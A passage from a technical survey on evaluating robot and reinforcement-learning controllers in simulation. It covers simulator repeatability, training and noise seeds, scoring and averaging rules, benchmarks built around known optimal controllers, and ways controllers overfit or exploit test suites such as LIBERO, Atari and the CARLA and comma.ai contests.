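Timing between programs is another source of differences. Robot software often runs the controller and the simulator as separate programs that exchange messages. If a message arrives late, the controller's command reaches the plant a few steps late. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) measured the number of simulation steps between an observation and the resulting action, using the robot simulator Gazebo and the messaging system ROS 2, and found that it varied from run to run. This is in effect a random delay that no scenario specified. Even one step of delay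 cut the small plant's stable range of gains roughly in half.

Haridevan and colleagues' own framework, GzDRL, runs the controller and the simulator in one program, which always applies the command, advances the simulation one step and then reads the new state. Over 100 repeats, its trajectories were effectively identical, while those from the ROS 2 set-up drifted apart. They limit the guarantee of repeatability to numerical states, so it does not cover camera images.

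### How repeatable real simulators are

Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. They sent two cars, two pedestrians, or two cars and a pedestrian along fixed routes and repeated each test 1,000 times. They also ran other software on the same computer to load its processors by up to 95%. For each test, they recorded the largest standard deviation in the position of any road user at any moment. They set a tolerance of 1 centimetre because a larger error could make it hard to tell a collision from a near miss.

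| Test | All data | Before any collision, load at most 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Less than a billionth of a centimetre |
| Pedestrians only | Less than a billionth of a centimetre | Less than a billionth of a centimetre |

Collisions reduced repeatability the most. About five seconds after a car hit a pedestrian, the path of a second car that had not been involved also began to vary between runs. Chance and colleagues advise ending a test at the first collision. Runs also varied more when the computer was busy. Giving the simulator a higher priority reduced this effect but did not remove it, and in an earlier trial the engine's own determinism settings did not significantly improve repeatability.

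These differences can be rare. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly, and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. A tester who stopped after 100 repeats would have had a nearly three in four chance of seeing none of these large deviations. An average over all the runs would also hide them, so the researchers report the largest deviation.

The figures come from one computer and a version of CARLA from several years ago. A conventional controller drove the cars along fixed routes. A learned controller that reacts to its surroundings could correct small differences or enlarge them.

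Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, examined seven newer simulators that run many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor. In each scene, a steel ball rolls down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide. The researchers fixed the seeds, switched off all deliberate randomness and ran 16 identical copies side by side, ten times over. They then matched the cubes' final positions between copies and between runs and calculated the average distance:

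| Simulator | Between copies in one run | Between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm |
| MJX | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 cm | 0.00 cm |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 cm | 0.00 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 cm | 1.39 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 cm | 2.15 cm |
| Madrona | 32.53 cm | 11.47 cm |

Isaac Lab and ManiSkill gave the same overall result in every run, although the copies within a run differed by about two cube widths. A scenario's outcome may therefore depend on which copy it runs in, so a tester should assign each scenario to the same copy for every controller. MuJoCo Playground's copies agreed within each run, but its results differed between runs. A tester who compared only the copies would wrongly conclude that the simulator repeats exactly.

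These results come from a single scene on a single computer, and other graphics cards or software versions may behave differently. A more repeatable simulator is also not necessarily more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues built the same slope in a laboratory, the cubes in Genesis, whose runs were repeatable, ended 4.78 centimetres from the real cubes on average, while those in the less repeatable MuJoCo Playground ended 3.38 centimetres away.

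Repeated runs with soft objects can diverge much further. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026), in *PhysLDM*, ran one scene five times from byte-identical inputs on a graphics processor, and matching points on the object ended up to 44 centimetres apart. They also ran 300 other scenes twice each. The final positions differed by more than 1% of the object's size in 23.7% of these scenes, and by more than 5% in 7.7%. The same simulator can repeat one scene closely and another badly, so a tester has to measure repeatability for each scenario.

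### Levels of repeatability

Two runs are *bit-identical* if every stored number is the same. A program can check this by comparing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each result. If repeated runs of the same controller are bit-identical, any difference between the results of an old controller and a new one must come from the controllers or from something the tester changed by mistake.

Runs are repeatable *within a tolerance* if they differ by less than a stated amount, such as the 1 centimetre for CARLA. The results in *GPUSimBench* are also repeatable in this sense, because a difference reported as 0.00 centimetres may not be exactly zero. The tolerance has to suit the scoring rule. If the small plant peaks at 0.299 in a test with a limit of 0.3, a variation of 0.005 between runs could turn a pass into a failure, so the result should count as undecided.

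At the *statistical* level, individual runs differ but their distribution stays the same. A single pass or failure then means little, so the tester has to report how often the controller passes. Averaging the runs can mislead. In *PhysLDM*, a soft key dropped on the ground fell in different directions in two runs, so the average of its final positions is one the key never reached.

Tests on real robots are repeatable only at this level. Mahajan and colleagues flew a small drone in the wind from two fans, with either an attachment that changed its aerodynamics or one weakened motor. They could keep the fans in place but could not replay the turbulence. RAYA completed all ten of its flights, and the three other controllers, also flown ten times each, completed none. A difference that large can be detected without giving the controllers the same random draws. With five flights for each of two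 controllers, if five of the ten were going to succeed whichever controller flew, a given controller would get all five by chance once in 252 times. Detecting the 3-point difference from the simulation would take thousands of real flights.

### Separating the training seed from the noise seed

The scores of a learned controller can vary because of the simulator, the noise in the test or the training. Each needs its own experiment:

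| Source of variation | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nothing, just repeat the run | Trained network and noise seed |
| Noise | Noise seed | Trained network |
| Training | Training seed | Training method and the set of test noise seeds |

Training seeds matter because training starts from random parameters and involves random exploration. To measure this effect, Haridevan and colleagues used PPO to train networks to hover a simulated drone. They trained five networks with the same seed and five with different seeds, for 500,000 steps each, and tested all ten on the same 20 episodes.

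| Training seeds | Average final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Five trainings with the same seed | 18.43 | 0.00 |
| Five trainings with different seeds | 18.08 | 1.27 |

The five trainings with the same seed produced bit-identical networks at every checkpoint. This helps anyone who wants to find a bug in the training program or rebuild a lost network. But the five trainings count as only one result, since more repeats would also have scored 18.43. They don't show what the method would produce with a different seed.

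Replaying one trained network has the same limitation. Suppose a researcher trains one network with method A and one with method B, then tests both in 10,000 scenarios with common random numbers. The result shows very precisely which network is better in those scenarios, but it gives almost no evidence about which method is better, because each method produced only one network.

For the hovering drone, if two networks come from the same method with different training seeds, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.27 × √2 ≈ 1.8, or about 10% of the average score. An apparent improvement of 10% could therefore easily be due to the seeds. The 1.27 is a rough estimate, because with only five trainings the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.8 and 3.6.

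More test runs can't make up for too few trainings. If a researcher trains T networks and tests each one with N noise seeds of its own, the variance of the overall average is

σ_train² / T + σ_noise² / (T N)

If σ_train is 1.27, as in the hovering task, and σ_noise is 4, testing one network 1,000 times gives a standard error of about 1.28, nearly all of it from training. Testing ten networks 20 times each gives about 0.49 with a fifth of the test runs. However, this requires training ten networks instead of one, and training often takes much more compute than testing, which is probably one reason so many studies train only a few networks.

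Common random numbers help little when comparing training methods. Two controllers can face the same gust, but two training methods with the same seed soon choose different actions and collect different data, so their runs then have little in common despite the shared seed.

The variation that matters depends on the decision. Someone who will install one finished network only needs to know how its performance varies with the noise, but someone who will retrain the controller every month also needs to know how performance varies between trainings. Mahajan and colleagues kept their learned components fixed throughout the evaluation, so their narrow intervals apply to those components and could be too narrow for retrained ones.

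## Scoring a run and adding up a suite

Every run produces a record of states, sensor readings and commands at each time step. To compare controllers, a tester has to reduce each record to a few numbers and then combine those numbers across all the scenarios. Which numbers the tester uses and how they combine them can each change which controller ranks first.

### Measures for a single run

In these formulas, e[k] is the distance between the target and the true state at step k, u[k] is the command, and the sums cover all the steps of the run:

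- Absolute error, Σ |e[k]|, counts every unit of error equally, whenever it occurs.
- Squared error, Σ e[k]², counts an error of 0.2 four times as heavily as an error of 0.1. It favours controllers that avoid large errors, even if small ones linger.
- Time-weighted error, Σ k |e[k]|, counts late errors most. It favours controllers that remove an error completely, even after a rough start.
- Overshoot is how far the state goes past the target, as a percentage of the change it had to make. It favours cautious controllers.
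- Settling time is the time after which the error stays inside a narrow band, often 2% of the change. It ignores the size of the error before then, and sensor noise can keep the state from ever settling.
- Control effort, Σ |u[k]|, and its rate of change, Σ |u[k] − u[k−1]|, favour controllers that save energy and spare the actuator.
- Limit violations have a count (the number of steps on which the state is beyond the limit) and a depth (the furthest it goes beyond).

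Controllers with the same error scores can behave very differently. If the small plant starts at x[0] = 1 with no disturbance and a perfect sensor, the state goes through 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with K = 4, and through 1, −0.5 and 0.25 with K = 14. Both gains give the same absolute, squared and time-weighted errors and the same settling time. But K = 14 overshoots by 50%, its control effort is 28 instead of 8, and its commands change by a total of 42 instead of 4.

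The next table compares K = 14 with the integral controller under a step disturbance of 1 lasting 50 steps:

| Measure | K = 14 | K = 4 and Ki = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Absolute error | 3.36 | 1.99 |
| Squared error | 0.227 | 0.203 |
| Time-weighted error | 85.0 | 19.7 |
| Control effort | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Rate of change of the command | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The integral controller has the larger error at first but then removes it, so its lead is largest on the time-weighted measure. The ranking also depends on the length of the run. After 20 steps it is reversed, with a squared error of 0.09 for K = 14 and 0.20 for the integral controller.

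Time-weighted error gets much worse if the same disturbance begins at step 100 instead of step 0, even though the controller behaves no differently. Restarting the clock whenever a disturbance begins avoids this.

Counting limit violations can also rank runs differently from measuring their depth. With the sensor that rounded to the nearest 0.5, the small plant exceeds its limit of 0.3 on five of the 50 steps, but never by more than about 0.02. With a perfect sensor and a one-step pulse of 8, it exceeds the limit on only two steps, but by as much as 0.5. The second run is worse if the limit marks a wall, but the first may be worse if every crossing wears out a part.

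### Requirements with deadlines

Some requirements combine a limit with a deadline. For example, the state might have to stay within 0.5 of the target throughout the run, and within 0.15 from step 3 onward. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing such requirements. It also gives each one a signed margin, called its *robustness*, which is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't.

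The margin for staying within a limit L at step k is L − |x[k]|. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the steps concerned, and "at some step" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.

Here is the calculation for the small plant with K = 4 after a one-step pulse of 4:

| Step | State | Margin to 0.5 | Margin to 0.15 | Smallest margin to 0.15 from this step on |
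|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

1. The state must always be within 0.5, so the first margin is the smallest value in the third column, 0.1.
2. The state must begin its stay within 0.15 at some step from 0 to 3, so the second margin is the largest of the first four values in the last column, 0.05.
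3. The run has to meet both conditions, so the robustness is the smaller of the two margins, 0.05.

The run passes, and it would still pass if every state changed by slightly less than 0.05. With K = 16, the states after the same pulse are 0.4, −0.28, 0.196 and −0.137. The state is still outside 0.15 at step 3, so the robustness is −0.046.

A single number for a timed requirement is convenient, but it reflects only one moment of the run, so a brief violation and a long one of the same depth get the same score. If a requirement involves several quantities, such as a temperature and a force, taking the smallest margin means comparing degrees with newtons unless the tester first divides each margin by its limit.

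### Runs that end early

Suppose a controller can earn up to 1 point per step in a run of 250 steps. Controller A earns 1.0 per step but crashes after 20 steps, while controller B earns 0.8 per step and finishes.

| | Total | Divided by the run's own length | Divided by 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, crashes after 20 steps | 20 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| B, finishes | 200 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Dividing a run's total score by the number of steps it lasted can rank a controller that crashed above one that finished the run. The cart-pole study by Glossop and colleagues gives a formula that divides this way, with each step earning exp(−J), where J is a weighted sum of squared errors in the state and the command. This is why SAC sometimes scored higher when it failed sooner.

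Dividing a run's total reward by its planned length handles runs that end early, because every missing step then counts as zero. This doesn't work for measures where lower is better, such as squared error. If a cart-pole falls after 20 of 250 planned steps, the other 230 count as zero error. The tester has to assign an error to each missing step, for example the squared error at the edge of the allowed range.

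Leaving failed runs out of the average creates a different bias, because a controller that fails in the hardest scenarios is then scored only on the easier ones. A report that includes errors for completed runs should compare the controllers on the scenarios that both completed and give the completion rates next to the errors.

### Mean, worst case and failure rate

The next table gives the largest distance from the target for each of two controllers in each of four scenarios. Each run lasts 50 steps, and the actuator cannot push harder than 2.

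| Scenario | K = 4 | K = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Step of 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| 1-cosine gust with a peak of 1, H = 5 | 0.174 | 0.067 |
| Step of 1, readings one step late | 0.232 | 0.282 |
| **Mean** | **0.212** | **0.142** |
| **Worst case** | **0.240** | **0.282** |

K = 14 has the better mean, but K = 4 has the better worst case. The mean is the right basis for choosing if the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, as with wasted heat, and if the mix of scenarios resembles the conditions of use. K = 14 has the better mean unless scenarios with late readings make up more than about two thirds of the suite. The worst case matters more if a single large error breaks something, or if nobody knows how often readings will be late. With late readings, K = 14 also keeps swinging for the whole run, which the largest error doesn't measure.

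A worst case covers only the scenarios in the suite. Adding scenarios can make it worse but not better, so worst cases from suites of different sizes are not comparable.

The failure rate depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.3, neither controller fails. With 0.25, K = 14 fails once and K = 4 never fails. With 0.22, K = 14 still fails once, but K = 4 fails twice. Reporting the margins along with the passes and failures shows how much the result depends on the limit.

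### Putting scenarios on a common scale

Some scenarios produce much larger errors than others and can dominate a mean. One remedy is to divide each score by a reference controller's score in the same scenario. The ordinary mean is a poor way to average these ratios because the result depends on which controller is the reference. If controller A has half of B's error in one scenario and twice B's error in another, the mean ratio with B as the reference is 1.25, which makes A look 25% worse. Using A as the reference also gives 1.25, which makes B look 25% worse. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both cases, so the controllers score the same.

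In Rosenthal's distillation tests, whether the language model or MPC scores better depends on whether their errors are summed or compared as ratios. Adding up the errors from the two kinds of start gives 62.45 for the language model and 162.46 for MPC, which favours the language model. Dividing the language model's errors by MPC's gives ratios of 0.36 and 10.3, with a geometric mean of about 1.9, which favours MPC. Both calculations are valid, but the sum gives equal weight to each unit of error, while the geometric mean gives equal weight to each doubling. Ratios also become erratic when the reference controller's error is close to zero.

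### Limits that an average cannot buy back

A suite can add a penalty to the score for breaking a safety limit, but averaging lets small improvements elsewhere offset a violation. If lower scores are better and a violation adds 10 points, one violation in 100 scenarios raises the mean score by 0.1. A controller with that violation would still beat one without it if smoother commands lowered its score by 0.11 per scenario.

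If no score should make up for a safety violation, the suite needs two stages. It first rejects any controller that breaks a safety limit, then ranks the rest by average score. The rejection rule becomes stricter as the number of runs grows, because random noise will eventually push almost any controller over a limit. The rule therefore has to specify the number of seeds or allow a small violation rate.

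### Five controllers and their rankings

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani scored the same controllers on about ten measures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025). Their extended journal version, published under the same title in 2026, has the same main results and more data on training.

The study compares four learned controllers with a conventional one, linear quadratic integral control (LQI), which calculates the best gains from a linear model of the plant and includes an integral term. The learned controllers use PPO, DDPG, TD3 (an improved DDPG) and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. Their reward in training was the negative of the cost function that LQI minimises, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands.

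The first plant is a simulated chemical reactor whose output initially moves in the wrong direction after a change of target:

| Measure | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of the change (s) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | **0.6** |
| Overshoot (%) | **0** | **0** | 0.1 | 12.6 | 34.5 |
| Settling time (s) | 7.7 | 6.1 | **3.3** | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Squared error | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | **1.0** | 1.2 |
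| Time-weighted error | 5.6 | 2.8 | **1.3** | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Control effort | **39.9** | 41.7 | 42.3 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| Rate of change of the command | 1.65 | **1.35** | 1.40 | 2.20 | 3.50 |

Each of the five controllers is best on at least one measure. On the second plant, two masses joined by a spring, the ranking by squared error is the reverse of the ranking by control effort. LQI has the smallest squared error (6.04) and the greatest effort (15.18), while TD3 has the largest squared error (8.56) and the least effort (4.52).

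The third plant is an underwater vehicle that has to turn to a new heading. The researchers ran it first in ideal conditions and then with sensor noise and an external disturbance:

| Measure | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, ideal | 15.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Squared error, disturbed | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Control effort, ideal | 11.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
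| Control effort, disturbed | 13.2 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 25.3 |

The noise and disturbance hardly affected squared error. But TD-MPC2 went from using the least control effort to using the most, and LQI did the reverse. The rate of change of the command rose from 10.0 to 12.4 for LQI and to more than 140 for all four learned controllers, a rate that could quickly wear out a real rudder.

In the same runs, TD3's squared error rose by 12%, while its time-weighted error rose from 3.3 to 48.1. The disturbances started late, which probably explains much of the difference. In the reactor test, the disturbance began after 15 seconds and the noise after 20, when an error counts 15 or 20 times as much as it does after one second.

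A fourth test used a real palm-sized drone that had to change its altitude. LQI had the lowest overshoot of the five controllers in simulation, at 17%, but the highest in flight, at 30%. TD3's overshoot fell from 37.5% in simulation to 21.7% in flight, where it was the lowest of the five.

### Weak points in the comparison

Agyei and colleagues gave the LQI baseline the same weights on every plant and acknowledge that these may not be the best ones, so it is not a well-tuned classical controller. In a harder test of the underwater vehicle, with actuator limits and dynamics missing from the model, LQI became unstable while the four learned controllers did not. The researchers attribute this to windup, the growth of the integral term while the actuator is at its limit. This LQI had none of the standard remedies for windup. The results table for that test omits LQI, which is reasonable for a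 run without a meaningful finite score, but an average over the published numbers would hide the failure.

The main results also come from the best of five trainings for each algorithm, chosen by the reward during training. For the underwater vehicle, the journal version also gives averages over all five:

| Controller | Overshoot, selected training | Overshoot, average of five | Settling time, selected training | Settling time, average of five |
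|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 10.1% | 10.2% | 4.5 s | 3.4 s |
| TD3 | 8.6% | 11.1% | 2.8 s | 3.5 s |
| PPO | 9.9% | 7.9% | 3.9 s | 3.5 s |
| TD-MPC2 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 3.5 s | 1.6 s |

TD3 settles fastest among the selected networks but ties for slowest on average across trainings. Agyei and colleagues say the small spread between trainings confirms that the selected networks are representative, but TD-MPC2's average settling time has a standard deviation of 2.4 seconds, which is larger than the average.

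A results table should show whether higher or lower is better for each row, because this can be confusing. For the two masses, the text describes LQI as having superior smoothness, although its commands had the highest rate of change, 45.86 compared with 10.91 for TD3.

The 2025 version concludes that no controller excelled in every respect and that the learned controllers performed little better than simple state feedback. The second conclusion relies on measures that are meaningful on their own, such as seconds and percentages. A ranking alone could not support it, because one controller always comes first even if all of them are poor.

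### Plants built around a known best controller

To judge how good the winner is, a tester needs to know the lowest possible cost, which is usually too hard to find for a given nonlinear plant. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) instead choose the lowest possible cost first and then construct a plant for which it is correct.

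A plant with one state shows how this works. Let each step cost 0.53x² + u², and let costs one step later count 0.8 times as much. Suppose we want the lowest possible total cost from any state x to be 1.25x². The plant is

x[k+1] = f x[k] + u[k]

and the task is to find f.

1. The controller has to minimise the cost of its command plus the discounted cost from the next state, which is u² + 0.8 × 1.25 (f x + u)² = u² + (f x + u)².
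2. The minimum is at u = −f x/2, where the expression equals f²x²/2.
3. The total cost must be 1.25x², so 1.25x² = 0.53x² + f²x²/2.
4. This gives f² = 1.44, so f = 1.2, and the best controller is u = −0.6x.

Without control, this plant is unstable because its state grows by 20% per step. Adding independent random noise with mean zero raises the lowest possible cost by a constant but leaves the best controller unchanged.

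The score for a learned controller is then its *optimality gap*:

gap = (its cost − lowest possible cost) / (lowest possible cost)

Without noise, u = −0.8x has a cost of about 1.34x², a gap of 7%, and u = −x has a cost of about 1.58x², a gap of 26%. The gaps show that the first controller is better and, unlike a ranking, also show that further training could reduce its cost by at most about 7%.

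In plants with many states, the same condition leaves the designer a lot of freedom. Ibrahim and colleagues use rotations that vary with the state to make the plant nonlinear while keeping the best controller exactly known. The learning algorithms have no access to this controller. The tests cover simulated multi-joint arms and vehicles whose commands take effect after a delay, and every algorithm gets the same starting states and noise.

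The table gives the average gap. A value of 59 means that the cost exceeded the lowest possible cost by 59 times that cost.

| Task | TD3 | PPO | SAC | A2C | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starting states | 59 | 332 | 165 | 2,360 | 2,290 |
| Arm, one starting state | 1,530 | 65 | 1,510 | 1,110 | 648 |
| Vehicle | 12,200 | 16 | 7,760 | 5,600 | 14,600 |

In a conventional benchmark, TD3 would have won the first row and PPO the other two. The gaps show that even these winners were very far from the best possible controller. TD3's lead in the first row is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval (36 to 86) overlaps those of SAC (46 to 347) and PPO (49 to 845). In the vehicle task, PPO and A2C (another standard algorithm) had far more training than the others, which may explain part of PPO's lead.

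A few disastrous runs can dominate averages like these. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore also plots the distribution of the gaps, which shows failures that a mean hides.

### Stopping the clock and measuring regret

The lowest possible cost covers an endless run, but a test has to stop. If a test of the one-state plant stops after one step, the best controller has accumulated only 0.89x² of its total cost of 1.25x², so it appears to do 29% better than the best possible. Ouerdane and colleagues correct this by adding the discounted lowest possible cost from the final state. In the example, this adds 0.36x², which brings the total to 1.25x² and the gap to zero.

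Both papers also report *regret*, a discounted sum over the run. At each step, it adds the cost of the controller's command and subtracts the cost of the best command in the same state. As printed, the formula includes the cost of being in a bad state in both terms, so that cost cancels and only the difference in control effort remains. In the one-state plant, a controller that does nothing has negative regret even though the state grows without limit. The gap doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer measure.

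### Comparing training methods across many plants

When the optimum is known, scores from different plants can also be compared without a reference controller. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an experiment with 160 unstable three-state plants. The experiment used two groups of 80 to train PPO with Adam and with RAdam, two routines for updating a network's weights. Dividing each controller's cost by the lowest possible cost for its plant put all the results on one scale.

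The variance of this ratio was about 2.6 times as large for one routine as for the other (p ≈ 0.00002), so the choice of routine affected how consistent the results were across plants. The significance test assumes that the ratios are normally distributed, which is doubtful because they cannot fall below 1 and can become very large, so the p-value is less reliable than it looks.

### Where the known optimum stops applying

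Ibrahim and colleagues assume independent Gaussian noise, quadratic costs and no hard constraints. Their follow-up also allows other kinds of noise with zero mean, finite variance and no correlation over time. That still excludes many of the disturbances in a typical fixed suite, such as steps, ramps and slowly varying gusts. Actuator and safety limits also need a different construction. The plants are artificial, so a small gap on a constructed arm does not establish that the same algorithm would do well on a real one.

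For a fixed scenario outside these assumptions, a planner that knows the disturbance in advance can give an approximate lower bound on the cost, as the ideal MPC does in Schulte and colleagues' cart-pole tests. A real controller may be unable to reach that bound.

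## Controllers fitted to the test suite

Once a suite and its scoring rule are public, developers can optimize controllers for the score. A higher score may come from a better controller or just from a closer fit to the suite. Developers can fit a controller to the suite by training it on conditions close to the test, repeatedly choosing between versions by their scores on the same suite, or using knowledge of the exact noise draws.

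### Training close to the test

Suppose that every scenario for the small plant has a step disturbance of 1 from the start, and that training adds a constant to the control law:

u[k] = −4 y[k] − 1

With a perfect sensor, the constant cancels the disturbance and the state stays at 0. If the disturbance is −1 instead, the state settles at −0.4 and breaks the limit of 0.3, while the plain controller with K = 4 settles at −0.2 and passes. New noise seeds would not expose the problem, because the disturbance step is the same for every seed.

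LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, has a similar weakness. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. They tested three vision-language-action models that score above 90% on the standard test. Two failed completely once an object's starting position shifted by more than 0.2 units, and the third failed beyond about 0.4. These failures could mean only that the models can't handle unfamiliar positions, but other results point more directly to memorised movements. A model still made the grasping motion after the researchers had removed the object, and carried out nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with gibberish.

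Some newer models are less fragile. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) adds seven kinds of change, including sensor noise, to make 10,030 tasks. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports success rates under noise of 15.2% for OpenVLA, 75.8% for its successor OpenVLA-OFT and 88.3% for the paper's own method. All three had trained only on standard LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT came out before LIBERO-Plus, so its developers cannot have tuned it to those tasks, but the scores alone cannot rule this out for later models. LIBERO-Plus now also has its own training set. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports results with and without training on it, but only the results without it test the model on unfamiliar kinds of change.

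More varied training reduces the problem, but how much variety is needed depends on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained controllers on different numbers of seeds, each of which fixed a starting state or a goal, and compared the average reward on those seeds with the average on 100 test seeds. About 10 training seeds were enough to close the gap for a two-link arm that swings itself upright, and 5 were enough for an arm that throws a ball into a box. When the arm had to hit a specified one of five boxes, a gap remained even with 100 training seeds.

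### Choosing the best score

Suppose that 20 versions of a controller all have a true average score of 50, and that measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2. The largest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured score will be about 53.7. With 100 versions, it will be about 55.

Shared noise draws reduce this effect. If they give the scores a correlation of 0.9, all versions share most of the luck, and the winner's expected excess over the others falls from 3.7 points to about 1.2. Exact replay can also hide the bias, because the winner gets the same inflated score every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) recommends a second, independent evaluation of a controller chosen for its best score during training. In a fixed suite, this evaluation needs new seeds.

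Pass-or-fail verdicts can be especially sensitive to the seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) retested 30 networks trained to solve tasks on small grid maps, using three new sets of random draws. The verdict on whether a network had learned the task changed for 8 of them, so keeping only the networks that passed would have selected partly for luck.

Selecting controllers by test score is still useful when the score correlates with performance in use. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simulated robots learned to drop a peg above a hole and grasp it again. This worked in simulation but required precise timing that a real gripper could not reliably achieve. The researchers therefore trained several policies with different seeds and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. They report that success under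 this noise correlated well with performance on the real robot.

Developers who score many versions also learn how to exploit the scoring rule. Entrants to CARLA's driving contest found that they could raise their scores by ending a run before the car finished its route, because penalties for infractions grew exponentially. For example, if each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7 and a car commits one in every fifth of the route, a car that finishes scores 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, while one that stops after three fifths scores 0.6 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.21.

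In March 2025 the organisers switched to a linear penalty to remove this advantage. They kept the same routes and scenarios but advise against comparing the new scores with the old ones.

### Memorised Atari games

The Atari 2600 games console had no source of randomness. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a test bed built on its games, each game always started in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result. Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this:

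1. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the resulting score.
2. It needs to try each sequence only once, because repeating it would give the same score.
3. It replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.

The Brute does not need to interpret the screen image. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

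Machado and colleagues responded with *sticky actions*. At every step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence that changes action ten times then has only a 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% chance of running exactly as planned. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a network that learns to play from the screen:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
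|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Memorisation beat DQN in only two of these five games, but a reader could not have told from the deterministic scores how fragile those two wins were. Sticky actions hardly affected DQN.

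Other kinds of randomness work less well. If only the starting position varies, the rest of the game is still deterministic, and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the player's actions with random ones can make a good player lose because of actions it didn't choose. *Dopamine* (2018), a software package for reinforcement learning research, adopted sticky actions as its default. With sticky actions, scores usually fell, but the better of two learning methods stayed ahead.

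Sticky actions only prevent memorisation if the repeated steps differ from run to run. If a suite replays the same ones from a fixed seed, the game becomes deterministic again and the Brute can memorise it too.

### comma.ai's steering challenge

comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, runs a public contest in which random draws are fixed in just this way. The simulator is a learned model that takes steering commands and predicts the car's sideways acceleration. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next step. There are 20,000 routes of 600 steps, and on each one the controller has to make the acceleration follow a target.

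An entrant's blog post, the last question's *RL is dumb but works* (2026), quotes the scoring rule:

cost = 50 × tracking cost + jerk cost

The tracking cost is 100 times the mean squared error, and the jerk cost penalises abrupt changes. In the entrant's reward, written to mirror this rule, jerk is the change in acceleration from one step to the next divided by 0.1 seconds, and its square is multiplied by 100. A steady tracking error of 0.05 metres per second squared adds 50 × 100 × 0.05² = 12.5 points. A random change of only 0.03 at every step adds 100 × (0.03/0.1)² = 9 points, so even small fluctuations incur a large penalty.

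The fluctuations come from the simulator. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to 1,024 possible accelerations, and the simulator draws one at random. According to the code in the post, the simulator computes its seed from the route's file name, so each route always gets the same sequence of random numbers.

A simplified example shows how much it helps to know the simulator's random numbers in advance. Suppose one steering command gives a 60% chance of the right acceleration and a 40% chance of too much. The simulator returns the right acceleration if its random number is below 0.6. A slightly gentler command gives a 20% chance of too little acceleration, 60% of the right amount and 20% of too much, so it works for numbers between 0.2 and 0.8. If the next number is unknown, both commands are equally likely to work. If it is known to be 0.7, the gentler command will work and the other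 will fail.

The entrant reports these costs, where lower is better:

| Controller | Random draws | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID baseline | Fixed for each route, unknown to the controller | About 85 |
| Learned policy | Fixed for each route, unknown to the controller | 42.206 |
| Search for the best commands on each route | Fixed for each route, known in advance | 18.29 |
| Learned policy | None, sampling switched off | About 10–11 |

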